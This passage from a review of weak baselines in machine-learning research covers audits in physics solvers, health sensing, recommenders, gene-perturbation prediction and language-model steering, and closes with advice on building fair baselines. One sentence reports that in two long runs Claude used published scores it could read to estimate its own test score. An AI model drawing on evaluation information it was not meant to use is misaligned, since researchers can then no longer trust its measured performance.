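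Sixty of the 76 papers, or 79 percent, broke at least one rule. Fourteen made fair comparisons and two were doubtful. Of the 60, 25 broke the second rule and the other 35 broke only the first, which is easier to follow because it often requires only rerunning the same solver on a coarser grid. Nine of the ten most cited papers had a weak baseline. The papers with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller gains.

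Deciding whether a solver is efficient takes judgment. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, and wrote to every paper's authors. They received 15 replies about 23 papers. In six of the replies, the authors disagreed with them, and they changed six entries as a result.

The review leaves out papers that compared a network only with other networks, so the 79 percent is the failure rate among papers that included a standard solver. That figure does not measure how many papers left one out. The review also leaves out physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy an equation directly, because researchers already know they are slower than standard solvers.

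### Results that go unreported

McGreivy and Hakim used those excluded networks to look for reporting bias, the tendency to publish good results and leave out bad ones. They collected 60 papers that used a standard solver to check a physics-informed network's accuracy, so the researchers must have known that the network was slower. Only seven of the 60 reported the relative speed, and five of those did so in the abstract. Among the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

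The contrast between those groups is partly due to how the papers were selected, since only those that reported a speed comparison could be among the 76. Even without that contrast, seven out of 60 is strikingly low, although some authors may have thought the slowness too well known to mention.

McGreivy and Hakim also checked a broader set of papers, those that cited one well-known work in the field. They found 232 whose abstracts described experimental results as good or bad. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both kinds, and none mentioned only negative ones. They describe their findings as evidence, but not proof, of reporting bias.

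If they are right, weak baselines and unreported failures both make published results too favorable to neural networks. Even a reader who discounted every unfair comparison would see too few cases in which the network did worse than the baseline.

### Guessing that a person feels as usual

A baseline can also be wrong for the question. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) examines algorithms that use data from phones and other sensors to predict people's daily stress or mood. Researchers often compare these algorithms with a population baseline, which predicts the same state for everyone. A personal baseline instead predicts each person's usual state.

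Suppose Ann feels stressed on nine days out of ten and Ben on one day out of ten. Always predicting "stressed" for both, the population baseline, is right half the time, while predicting each person's usual state is right 90 percent of the time. An algorithm could also reach 90 percent by learning to identify the phone's owner from its location and then predicting that person's usual state. It would beat the population baseline by 40 points but never detect Ann's calm day or Ben's stressful one, which are the changes that monitoring is meant to detect.

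DeMasi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used phone location records to predict stress and happiness in two public datasets, with 15 and 31 usable participants. The algorithms easily beat the population baseline, but not the personal one:

| Wrong predictions | Personal baseline | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stress | 29.19% | 29.09% |
| Friends and Family, happiness | 16.51% | 18.67% |
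| Friends and Family, stress | 25.17% | 23.35% |

None of the differences in the algorithm's favor was statistically significant. The paper calls the difference between the algorithm and the baseline "user lift" and recommends calculating it for each person. The baseline takes each person's usual state from the whole dataset, including the days being predicted, which makes it slightly stronger than it would be in practice. People with mood disorders may also vary more than these volunteers, which would give an algorithm more to detect.

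The literature review used two fixed Google Scholar searches to find papers since 2010 that predicted people's own reports of mood or stress from sensor data, with repeated reports from each person. About 23 percent gave a personal baseline. The other 77 percent ignored the patient's usual state, but that figure combines papers that gave only a population baseline, the wrong one here, with papers that gave no baseline. Only about half of all the papers gave a population baseline, so at least a quarter gave neither.

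### Recommending items

Some audits rerun experiments from the papers they collect to test the baselines instead of judging them from the text. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, did this for recommender systems, which suggest products or articles based on a user's past choices. They searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 full-length papers that proposed a neural method for producing a short list of recommendations.

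"Are We Really Making Much Progress?" (Ferrari Dacrema et al., 2019) examined 18 papers on neural recommendation methods. The researchers counted a paper as reproducible if its code worked with minimal changes and at least one of its datasets was available. They contacted authors who had not published these and waited 30 days. Only seven papers qualified. Simple methods, such as recommending items similar to those a person already liked, often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

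Collaborative Memory Networks, a neural method from 2018, was one of the six. The table gives its hit rate, which is how often the top five suggestions included an item the person had chosen.

| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 0.180 | 0.167 | 0.543 |
| Items similar to past choices | 0.812 | 0.697 | 0.382 |
| Random walk between people and items | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.351 |
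| Collaborative Memory Networks | 0.807 | 0.687 | 0.420 |

On the first two datasets, the simple methods win by less than two points, so the network performs about as well but needs much more computing. On Epinions, the network beats the other personalized methods, but recommending the most popular items to everyone does far better. The original paper left out that popularity baseline. It included the method based on similar items, but without a standard adjustment for items with few ratings, and didn't explain how that method was tuned.

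Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings for each simple method and ran each neural method at the settings its inventors had published for the same data. That seems fair, since the inventors had presumably tuned them.

The result for the full set of 18 papers is uncertain because 11 could not be reproduced. If all 11 had strong results, simple methods would rival 6 of the 18, and if none did, 17. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), similarly found that simple methods beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

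Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also explain how weak baselines spread when papers compare new neural methods only with earlier neural ones. If the first neural method in a field beat only weak baselines, a second can beat the first and still lose to a well-tuned simple method. Each later paper can then cite a longer record of improvement.

### Counting baselines for test oracles

A recent count from software testing is much less informative. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed studies that used a language model to write a test oracle or act as one. They searched three databases of research papers, followed citations from the studies they found, and kept 83 peer-reviewed studies. Of these, 65 compared their method with some baseline and 18 did not.

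At most 65 of the comparisons are sound, because the count includes studies that compared their model with NoException, EvoSuite, an older neural tool, or the same model given a shorter prompt. Schloegel and colleagues' count of fuzzing papers is more useful because it names the tools, so a reader can look up which is stronger.

It would also be hard for a later auditor to grade these baselines the way Yang and colleagues did, because they had a shared collection with scores going back to 2004, whereas 53 of the 83 oracle studies used their own benchmarks. The studies also differed in what they measured. Researchers judged oracles against ones already known to be correct in 52 studies, but they used planted faults to check whether the oracles catch anything in only 13. A baseline that does well on the first kind of measure may do poorly on the second.

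### From a count to the size of the error

A count treats every weak baseline alike, but the damage varies enormously. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the papers with stronger solvers, and six of the ten show the range:

| Machine-learning method | Original claim | Against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Bar-Sinai's method for coarse grids | 4 to 8 times fewer unknowns | 2 to 4 times fewer |
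| Kochkov's fluid solver | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| DeepONet | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Tang's solver for Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

All six are among the 60 papers with weak baselines. The gain halved in one and vanished or reversed in four. Overall, the stronger solver beat machine learning in seven of the ten reruns. The reruns mostly covered highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where standard solvers are especially good, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

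Even a fair speed comparison leaves out the cost of producing the training data and training the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many times somebody must use the network before it saves time overall:

N = (data time + training time) / (solver time × (1 − 1/speedup))

If generating the data and training the network take ten hours and the solver takes one second per run, a network that is seven times faster saves time overall after 42,000 uses.

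Audits provide even less evidence about intent. Lin wrote that he wasn't accusing anyone of misconduct and suspected ordinary confirmation bias. McGreivy and Hakim add that choosing the fastest solver for an equation is hard even for specialists with years of experience, and many machine-learning researchers lack that background. But inexperience doesn't explain three of their 60 papers, which reported a comparison with a stronger baseline in the results or an appendix but gave the comparison with the weaker one in the abstract.

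## Simple baselines rebuilt for published deep-learning results

Auditors usually judge a paper's baselines from its text, because building a missing baseline for someone else's problem takes time and knowledge of the task. Ellington and colleagues instead had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, write a competing program for each of 36 published results in which deep learning had done well on a scientific problem. The typical program achieved nearly all of the published gain.

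### A baseline for each of 36 papers

The 36 tasks come from open-access papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and some of their sister journals. Each task requires a prediction that a computer can score, such as the strength of a composite material or the speed of an enzyme. AI agents picked the tasks out of the papers and rebuilt them from public data, and the researchers checked that the tasks were suitable. The researchers stopped at the first set that covered eight scientific fields with at least three tasks each, and ignored baseline scores when choosing tasks.

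Claude had five separate attempts at each task. In each one, it received the training data, the test inputs without their answers and a written description, and wrote one program. The program ran once, for at most 30 minutes on four CPU cores, with no GPU, internet access or pretrained network. A grader outside the system then compared the predictions with the hidden answers. Simple baseline strength is the share of the published method's gain over a trivial predictor that the baseline achieves, and each task's result is the median across its five attempts.

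Over the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5 percent and the mean was 85.7 percent. Six tasks with a strength below 50 percent account for much of the difference. The baseline matched or beat the published score on 12 tasks.

These baselines are simple more in their resources than in their methods. The instructions called for "a reasonable baseline model" and allowed anything that would run on the equipment. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a toolkit for building neural networks. A program that ties with a published network may therefore be a smaller neural network itself. A tie suggests that the published method's special design, pretraining or extra computing added little, but it doesn't prove that the task doesn't need a neural network.

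A high strength is better evidence than a low one, because a program that matches the published score shows that a simple method can do the job, provided the rebuilt task has no flaw, while a program that falls short may only be a bad program. Ellington and colleagues found such a flaw in a side experiment and dropped the task, because the number of times each row appeared in the test file revealed its label. All six low-scoring tasks supply raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates instead of a table of features, and a large network might be expected to help most with such inputs. But several other tasks with raw inputs had strengths near 100 percent, and at least one attempt crashed on each of the six.

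Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no score. Ordinary bugs in Claude's programs, such as arrays of the wrong shape, caused 22 of these failures, and the other occurred because the task's scoring code needed a library that the system lacked. The medians exclude these attempts. Counting them as zero would lower the mean strength to 79.6 percent but leave the median unchanged. On one task, predicting an energy level in molecules, four of the five attempts failed, so that task's result comes from a single program.

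### What Claude knew in advance

At least 23 of the 36 task descriptions state the published score, and Claude read the description in every attempt. Knowing the score helps most when choosing among several versions of a program, but each program ran only once. The researchers searched the programs and found none that used the published score.

Memory is a more serious concern, because Claude may have seen the papers or even the test data during its training. A side experiment on nine tasks, four of them from the main set, gives some evidence on this. Ellington and colleagues withheld the task description, masked the published scores in the text of each paper and then removed more and more of the material:

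| What Claude received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper and all training data | 0.88 |
| Abstract and all training data | 0.83 |
| All training data, no paper | 0.82 |
| Abstract and half of the training data | 0.80 |
| Abstract and a tenth of the training data | 0.62 |
| Abstract and test inputs, no training data | 0.17 |
| Abstract only | 0.00 |
| Only the names and types of the data columns | 0.00 |

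Claude scored only 0.17 when given the test inputs alone, which suggests it wasn't recalling the test answers. Removing the paper made little difference, so most of the strength came from the training data. Claude could still have remembered which kinds of model suit which kinds of data, as a human expert would.

The description mattered a lot on one task, predicting a person's finger force from electrical recordings. The strength was 1.01 in the main study and 0.15 in the side experiment, even with the full paper. The main study's description included an instruction to use a separate model for each person and direction of movement, which the side experiment left out.

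More computing time helped a little. The mean strength on the nine tasks was 0.88 after one 30-minute run, 0.88 after a run of up to 150 minutes, and 0.96 when Claude could revise its program for five hours. With so few tasks, none of the gains was statistically significant. Claude could also read the published scores in the longer runs but not in the 30-minute ones, and in two of the five-hour attempts it used them to estimate its own test score.

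### How far the 36 results reach

Ellington and colleagues compared Claude's programs with the published scores and didn't rerun the published methods. Some tasks could not be rebuilt exactly because the data or code had changed since publication. For 13 tasks, the paper reports a single score for several test sets, but the baseline ran on only one of them. However, the published score used for comparison was usually the best in the paper's table, which favored deep learning. On one task it was the best of 488 configurations.

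The sample also contains only papers with public data, so it can't show whether papers with private data have weaker or stronger baselines.

Even at a strength of 95.5 percent, a baseline's error can be much larger than the network's. Friedman made a similar argument about Hand's ratio. On one of the 36 tasks, predicting the energy that holds clusters of metal atoms together, the trivial predictor's average error is 913 units and the published network's is 41. A baseline with a strength of 95.5 percent would have an error of about 80, almost twice the network's. On the enzyme task, by contrast, the published network explains 21 percent of the variation in speed and a baseline of the same strength would explain 20 percent, a difference few users would notice.

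### Medical models that a simpler one could replace

When two models score almost the same, other considerations can decide which one to use. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) reran four well-cited medical prediction studies alongside carefully tuned simple models, mainly logistic regression. One of the four studies used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to detect heart disease, and reported 96 percent accuracy on patients from Cleveland. In the rerun, the transformer reached 90 percent and logistic regression reached 87 percent, a difference of one patient in a test set of only about 30.

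Wolfrath and colleagues then tried both models on patients from other hospitals:

| Patients from other hospitals | Transformer | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 74% |
| Share of heart disease cases found | 65% | 81% |
| Share of healthy people correctly cleared | 79% | 64% |

A hospital that wants to miss as few cases as possible would choose the logistic regression, although the model would wrongly flag more healthy people. Doctors can also see how much each risk factor contributes to its prediction.

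Wolfrath and colleagues found that simple models ranked Covid-19 patients by risk of death better than a published neural network. The neural network ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent for logistic regression when they gave extra weight to the rare deaths. The original paper had included simple baselines but had not adjusted them this way.

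The network's 90 percent accuracy was also lower than the 98 percent accuracy of predicting that every patient survives, since only 1.83 percent died.

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

Everyone could agree on what a good prediction was in the medical studies, but biologists who predict the effects of gene changes have disagreed about this for two years. Over the same period, they have also disagreed about whether the comparisons in which simple baselines did better were fair.

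Biologists can measure how active each gene is in thousands of single cells. In a perturbation experiment, they turn one gene up or down with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, and record how the activity of the other genes changes. Testing every gene in every kind of cell, let alone every pair of genes, would be too expensive, so a model that predicts the results of untried experiments would be valuable. Several groups have trained "foundation models" on data from millions of cells, partly to make such predictions.

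*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models, including scGPT and scFoundation, and two other neural methods, GEARS and CPA. The first experiment used data in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. Each model trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

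One baseline predicted no change at all. The other, the additive baseline, added up the separate effects of the two genes:

prediction for A and B together = A alone + B alone − neither

Suppose a third gene's activity is 2 in untreated cells, 3 when gene A is turned up and 2.5 when gene B is. The additive baseline predicts 3 + 2.5 − 2 = 3.5 when both are turned up. It uses no data from pairs and can't represent interactions between genes. All seven neural models had larger errors than this baseline over the 1,000 most active genes.

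A more complicated model should be able to predict interactions, where the effect of a pair differs from the sum of the individual effects, beyond what a simple model can. This difference was clear in 5,035 of 124,000 possible cases. None of the neural models was better at finding these cases than the baseline that predicts no change. That baseline finds some of them because it always predicts a smaller effect than the sum, and in most of the real interactions the effect was indeed smaller.

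The second experiment tested how well models could predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was not perturbed in the training data. One baseline always predicted the average result of all the perturbations in the training data. The other was a linear model that described each gene and each perturbation by ten numbers and fitted a small table of weights to combine them. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues left out scFoundation and CPA, which didn't suit the task. None of the neural models they tested consistently beat either baseline. The best predictor was a linear model that had learned its description of each perturbation from experiments on another type of cell.

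Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the researchers kept the original version. They also examined the baselines in the papers that introduced GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation. Some of those comparisons were with CPA, which was not designed to predict unseen perturbations. The linear model in scGPT's comparison appears to have been a trivial predictor, predicting no change for every unseen gene.

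Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, reported that their own simple baseline beat the best neural methods. In a ten-dataset test in *Systema*, a framework for evaluating such predictions, averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

### The case against the metrics

Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, argued that the average wins because of how researchers keep score. They gave two reasons.

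Perturbed cells share differences from untreated cells that depend little on which gene was targeted. A common score measures how well the predicted change from untreated cells correlates with the real one. The average across perturbed cells captures the shared part of that change, so it scores well without any information about the gene. When Mejia and colleagues artificially increased the shared difference in two real datasets, the average's score rose.

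Second, most perturbations strongly affect only a few genes. Predicting the average therefore gives a small mean error, because it is nearly right for the thousands of unaffected genes even though it is wrong for the few strongly affected ones.

Mejia and colleagues tested the metrics themselves by dividing the cells that had received each perturbation into two halves and using one half to predict the other. This amounts to repeating the experiment, so it should beat almost any model. But on one dataset it had the worst ordinary error of all the predictors they compared, including a constant prediction, because each half contained only 32 cells and its measurements were noisy. Ordinary error is therefore a poor way to compare models on that dataset.

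They proposed a weighted error instead:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ (actualᵢ − predictedᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is large if gene i responds differently to this perturbation than to the others. With this metric, the repeated experiment scored best and the average scored poorly. They also retrained GEARS to minimize the weighted error. On pairs of genes, its median score on a related scale rose from −0.07 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect and the average can't score above 0. On unseen genes the gain was smaller, and GEARS beat the average only on the 5 percent of perturbations that affected the most genes.

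However, the comparison on pairs didn't include the additive baseline, which had beaten all seven neural models in the earlier study. A follow-up, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, covers 14 datasets and 13 metrics. It reports that neural models beat the average, the no-change prediction and linear models on the well-calibrated metrics, but beat the additive baseline only "in some cases".

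In their November talk *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) accepted that shared effects inflate the average baseline's score when researchers measure change from untreated cells. They also pointed out problems with the alternatives. For example, scoring only the genes that changed most doesn't penalize a model for predicting changes in genes that stayed the same. Weighting genes has a milder form of the same problem, because genes that didn't respond get weights near zero.

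### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. When scored on the predicted activity of every gene, most methods had correlations above 0.95 on most datasets, because perturbations barely change the activity of most genes. The methods ranked differently when scored on the predicted changes in activity. For perturbations of two genes at once, additive and linear baselines often beat the neural models when the training data included perturbations of at least one of the two genes.

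The neural method PerturbNet was clearly the best at identifying which genes had changed. It predicts a whole population of cells instead of one average cell, so its predictions have a more realistic spread. By contrast, scGPT's predictions moved closer to the overall average as the researchers trained it more.

A month later, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, found a new fault in one of the scores for how well models identify changed genes. Many models predict one average cell, and the evaluation software copies that prediction until there are as many copies as real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the copying multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. Even a baseline that predicts untreated cells for every perturbation appeared to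 show significant effects in 69 percent of cases.

Panagopoulos and colleagues reduced the problem by scoring only the 50, 100 or 200 genes that changed most. These are the results for six of their eight methods, averaged over six datasets of unseen genes:

| Method | Error | Correlation | Most-changed genes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with a catalogue of gene functions | 0.127 | 0.548 | 7.2% |
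| Random forest with scFoundation's gene descriptions | 0.118 | 0.519 | 7.1% |
| Average of the training data | 0.124 | 0.489 | 6.7% |
| Linear model from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 0.143 | 0.477 | 6.1% |
| GEARS | 0.165 | 0.452 | 6.3% |
| LPM, a neural method | 0.251 | 0.267 | 4.4% |

The two random forests, a standard method that averages many decision trees, did best overall, and the average beat both GEARS and LPM on all three measures. The linear model, the baseline in the title of the 2025 paper, did worse than the average. The foundation model scFoundation was still useful as a source of information about genes for a random forest, which made the predictions. Even the best method identified only about 7 percent of the genes that changed most.

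Neither benchmark included the other's winner, so we can't tell from them whether PerturbNet would beat a random forest. Panagopoulos and colleagues also ran every method at its default settings, so they didn't test networks retrained with a weighted error. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports that this kind of retraining improves several families of models.

The most recent evidence still favors simple methods on unseen genes. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a linear baseline beats every neural variant on a widely used dataset, and the best of three neural variants correlates at only 0.207 with the true changes. Copying the measured results of similar perturbations reaches 0.211 when GEARS selects the perturbations, and 0.592 when the researchers select them using the true answers. The main difficulty may be knowing which familiar gene a new one resembles, which would explain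 why a catalogue of gene functions helps.

The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models beat simple baselines. On pairs of genes, the additive baseline remains hard to beat. On unseen genes, the average performs poorly under some metrics and well under others, and the random forest is now the most important simple baseline for a new method to beat.

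### Steering language models

Simple baselines have also challenged sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for understanding language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by the text that activates it, such as "mentions of bridges". They can then look for a concept by checking its feature, or steer the model toward the concept by turning the feature up.

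*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods for detecting concepts in text and steering a model's replies toward them, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It took its 500 concepts from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, which should have favored the autoencoders. One baseline was prompting, which means asking the model to do the task. Another was difference-in-means, which subtracts the model's average internal activity on text without the concept from its average on text with it. A detection score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the steering score combines the three ratings.

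| Method | Detecting a concept | Steering toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

The detection comparison was slightly uneven because difference-in-means learns from labeled examples and the sparse autoencoder doesn't. Using the same examples to choose the best feature for each concept raised the autoencoder's detection score to 0.92, so most of its deficit came from features whose labels didn't fit them well. Even the better-chosen features added almost nothing on this test, though, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.91. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

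Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) later explained part of the failure in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They found that the features that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that make a model write about it. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better, which made sparse autoencoders comparable to some methods that learn from labeled examples. Tripling the original score of 0.17 would still give only about 0.5, well below the score for prompting.

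*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), by some of the AxBench researchers, introduced a better way to train steering directions, which narrowed the gap with prompting but didn't close it. When the goal was to stop a model from mentioning a concept, users could get around a prompt with adversarial instructions, while steering the model's internal activity held up better, an advantage the original scores had missed.

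## What a sound set of baselines contains

A good baseline set contains every method that could prove the paper's claim wrong. To build one, researchers can write the claim as a single sentence that states the task, the measure and the budget, then include any baseline that would force them to change the sentence if it tied with their method. "Our tool is better at finding bugs" is too vague for this test. A usable version is "Our tool finds more existing bugs in Java classes than other tools do at the same cost, because it shows the model how the rest of the program calls each method." This version covers the number of bugs found, the lead over other tools and the reason for it, and a different baseline can refute each part.

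### Seven baselines and the mistakes they prevent

Most claims about new neural methods need some or all of these baselines:

| Baseline | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Trivial predictor | The method has learned something useful, when a constant answer scores as well |
| Simple baseline, set up with care | The task needs a complex method |
| Strongest current rule-based tool | People who use that tool today should switch |
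| Strongest current neural method | The new idea is an advance, when an existing network does as well |
| Plain model | The added machinery earned the score, when the language model inside it did |
| Same model at equal budget | The design of the machinery matters, when extra attempts would do as much |
| Ablations | A particular component caused the gain, when another part did |

The plain model's score is roughly what a user could get with almost no effort or expense. The equal-budget run gives the same model the new method's budget for repeated attempts or for a simple loop that feeds its earlier work back to it. If the new method beats the plain model but only ties with the equal-budget run, the result shows only that a larger budget helps.

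When the strongest competing method isn't obvious, researchers can try two or three candidates on validation tasks and keep the best. McGreivy and Hakim recommend something similar for equation solvers. They also recommend asking a specialist and stating any remaining doubt in the paper.

It also helps to run the baselines from fastest to slowest. A trivial predictor usually takes minutes, and if it ties with the new method, researchers can rethink the method before running the rest.

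### Conditions for a fair baseline

Every method should get the same training data, the same test items and the same information about each item. If the new method needs something extra, such as documentation or the code of other classes, at least one baseline should get it too. Methods that use a language model should all run on the same version of the same model. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so running all the methods in the same week is safer than comparing new results with last year's.

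Each baseline also needs tuning comparable to the new model's. This takes some judgment because equal computing time can allow very different numbers of trials. In the time a network takes to finish four trials, a linear model may finish 500. Researchers who report both computing time and number of trials let readers decide whether the baseline was tuned fairly. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) point out in *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, that a baseline can be weak simply because researchers chose its settings by a different procedure from the one they used for the new model.

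A good tool can lose most of its strength outside its recommended configuration. Nicolae and colleagues tested fuzzers on four programs with and without persistent mode, a common way to speed up fuzzing. Without it, AFL++ reached 56 to 84 percent fewer edges, while AFL lost at most 9 percent on three of the programs and 35 percent on the fourth. This may explain why AFL++ did worse than AFL in an earlier study that ran both without persistent mode. Neuzz's inventors dispute how Nicolae and colleagues set up persistent mode, so the exact losses are uncertain, but the AFL++ manual recommends using it.

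Repeated runs show whether a gap is larger than the noise. Suppose two methods' scores each vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 5 runs of each, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between their averages is about 2.9 points. The margin falls to about 1.9 points with 10 runs and 1.0 with 30, the number Nicolae and colleagues recommend for fuzzers. A 2-point gain would therefore be within the margin of error after 5 runs but well outside it after 30.

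*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers justify how many runs they use, without setting a specific number. They can use a power analysis to calculate how many runs they need to detect a difference of a given size, or add runs until the average stops changing. Single runs are still common. In a survey by Cao and colleagues that the guidelines cite, 64 percent of 572 code benchmarks released between 2014 and 2025 reported only one run.

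More runs don't remove the noise from the choice of test items. When two tools are tested on the same 200 bugs, only the bugs that exactly one tool finds help show which tool is better. McNemar's test, which the guidelines list for yes-or-no outcomes, uses only these bugs. If the new tool finds 20 bugs that the baseline misses, and the baseline finds 10 that the new tool misses, the new tool leads by 5 percentage points. But two equally good tools would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

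Finally, a paper should report how much money, time and tokens each method used, name the hardware, and give a reason for every baseline it omits. One sentence is usually enough for the reason, such as "the rival's code is not public". Readers can check a stated reason, but without one they can't tell an oversight from an attempt to hide a bad result.

### A worked example: a Java test generator

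Suppose a team has built the test generator from the opening example, which shows a language model how the rest of the program calls each method. The team runs every tool on the buggy version of each class, uses bugs that developers reported after the model's training cutoff, and repeats every run ten times.

| Baseline | Setting | Claim it tests | Result that would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
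| Trivial predictor: NoException | The new tool's own tests without their oracles, so that they fail only on an exception | The tool's oracles find bugs | These tests find as many bugs with no more false alarms |
| Simple baseline: copied assertions | The new tool's prefixes, each with the assertion from the most similar test already in the project | Good oracles need a language model | Copying finds as many bugs with no more false alarms |
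| Rule-based: Randoop, and EvoSuite's prefixes with NoException | Recommended settings, same time per class as the new tool | The tool beats what Java teams can already run | Either one finds as many bugs with no more false alarms |
| Neural: the best recent language-model generator | Its inventors' prompts, with the new tool's model version and token limit | The tool beats its neural rivals | The rival catches up once it runs on the same model |
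| Plain model | The whole class, a short request for tests that expose bugs, and the same repair loop | The machinery helps | The gap is within the margin of error |
| Same model at equal budget | The plain model's prompt, repeated until it has used as many tokens as the new tool, with all the tests pooled | The machinery uses tokens better than repetition does | The pooled tests find as many bugs for the same number of failures checked |
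| Ablation | The full tool without the calling information, with the same rounds and tokens | The calling information causes the gain | The bug count barely changes |

EvoSuite's assertions would record the buggy behavior as correct, so its test prefixes run with NoException here. If the team also claimed better regression tests, EvoSuite should keep its assertions for that experiment.

Besides bug counts, the team should report precision and the number of bugs a developer would find after checking a fixed number of failures. These measures matter most for the equal-budget run, because combining many sets of tests also combines their false alarms.

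Since EvoSuite fails on newer versions of Java, the team should report two scores for it, one that counts the classes it fails on as zero and one that covers only the classes every tool can process.

A tie with one baseline may undermine only some of a paper's claims. If the plain model, the equal-budget run and the ablation all score well below the new tool but Randoop ties with it, the team can still report that calling information helps language models write tests. It should drop the claim that its tool is better than what Java teams already have.

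### Tabular prediction and physics solvers

For other tasks the kinds of baseline stay much the same, but different methods fill them:

| Baseline | Prediction from a table of data | Solver for a physical equation |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial predictor | The most common outcome or the average, for each person if the data contain repeated records | No change from the starting state |
| Simple baseline | Linear or logistic regression, with skewed variables transformed | A standard solver on a coarse grid |
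| Current practice | The scoring rule in use, such as a hospital's risk score | An efficient solver for that equation, at equal accuracy or equal time |
| Strongest learned rivals | Tuned boosted trees and the best recent neural method | The best recent neural solver |
| Equal budget | The same tuning time, with the number of trials reported | The same hardware, or a reason for the difference |

Ablations work the same way in both cases. If the method doesn't use a language model, a standard network without the new component replaces the plain model.

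On tabular data, a simple baseline can also expose leakage, where information about the answer slips into the inputs. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues describe a model from the health-technology company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One of its inputs was whether the patient had a prescription for antibiotics, which doctors typically write after they diagnose sepsis. A one-line rule that predicts sepsis for every patient prescribed antibiotics might have scored well enough to raise suspicion. Comparing two complex models that both received this input would not have revealed the problem.

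The strongest baseline for a machine-learned physics solver depends on the equation. For equations like Poisson's, which fluid simulations often solve to find the pressure, McGreivy and Hakim suggest a direct solver on small problems and multigrid, which combines coarse and fine grids, on large ones. For flows with shocks, such as air around a supersonic wing, they recommend finite-volume methods, which track what crosses the edges of each grid cell. For smooth flows, they suggest pseudo-spectral methods where these apply, or discontinuous Galerkin methods. They advise against first-order methods for fluids, because these blur the solution unless the grid is very fine.

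They also warn against timing a network trained for one equation against a general-purpose package, which is slower because it is designed to handle many equations. Ideally, a paper plots runtime against accuracy for every method, since a speedup figure holds at only one level of accuracy.

### Published guidance and how binding it is

One of the 32 items in the REFORMS checklist requires authors to justify that they compared their model with appropriate baselines. The accompanying notes add that they should explain how they trained and optimized those baselines. The checklist is for studies that use machine learning to answer a scientific question, so it does not cover papers that introduce new machine-learning methods. Authors and referees decide which items apply, and journals can choose whether to require a completed checklist.

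The software-engineering guidelines separate what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do, and nearly all the advice on choosing baselines is "should". Researchers should compare a language-model tool with cheaper traditional methods where possible, include an open model, and discuss whether a small improvement justifies the resources it consumed. The section on baselines has no rule about the plain model or equal budgets. Reviewers would typically ask for a revision if information about baselines is missing. The organizers of ESEIW (2026), a week of meetings on empirical software engineering, scheduled a voluntary half-day tutorial on applying the guidelines, so researchers are starting to adopt them.

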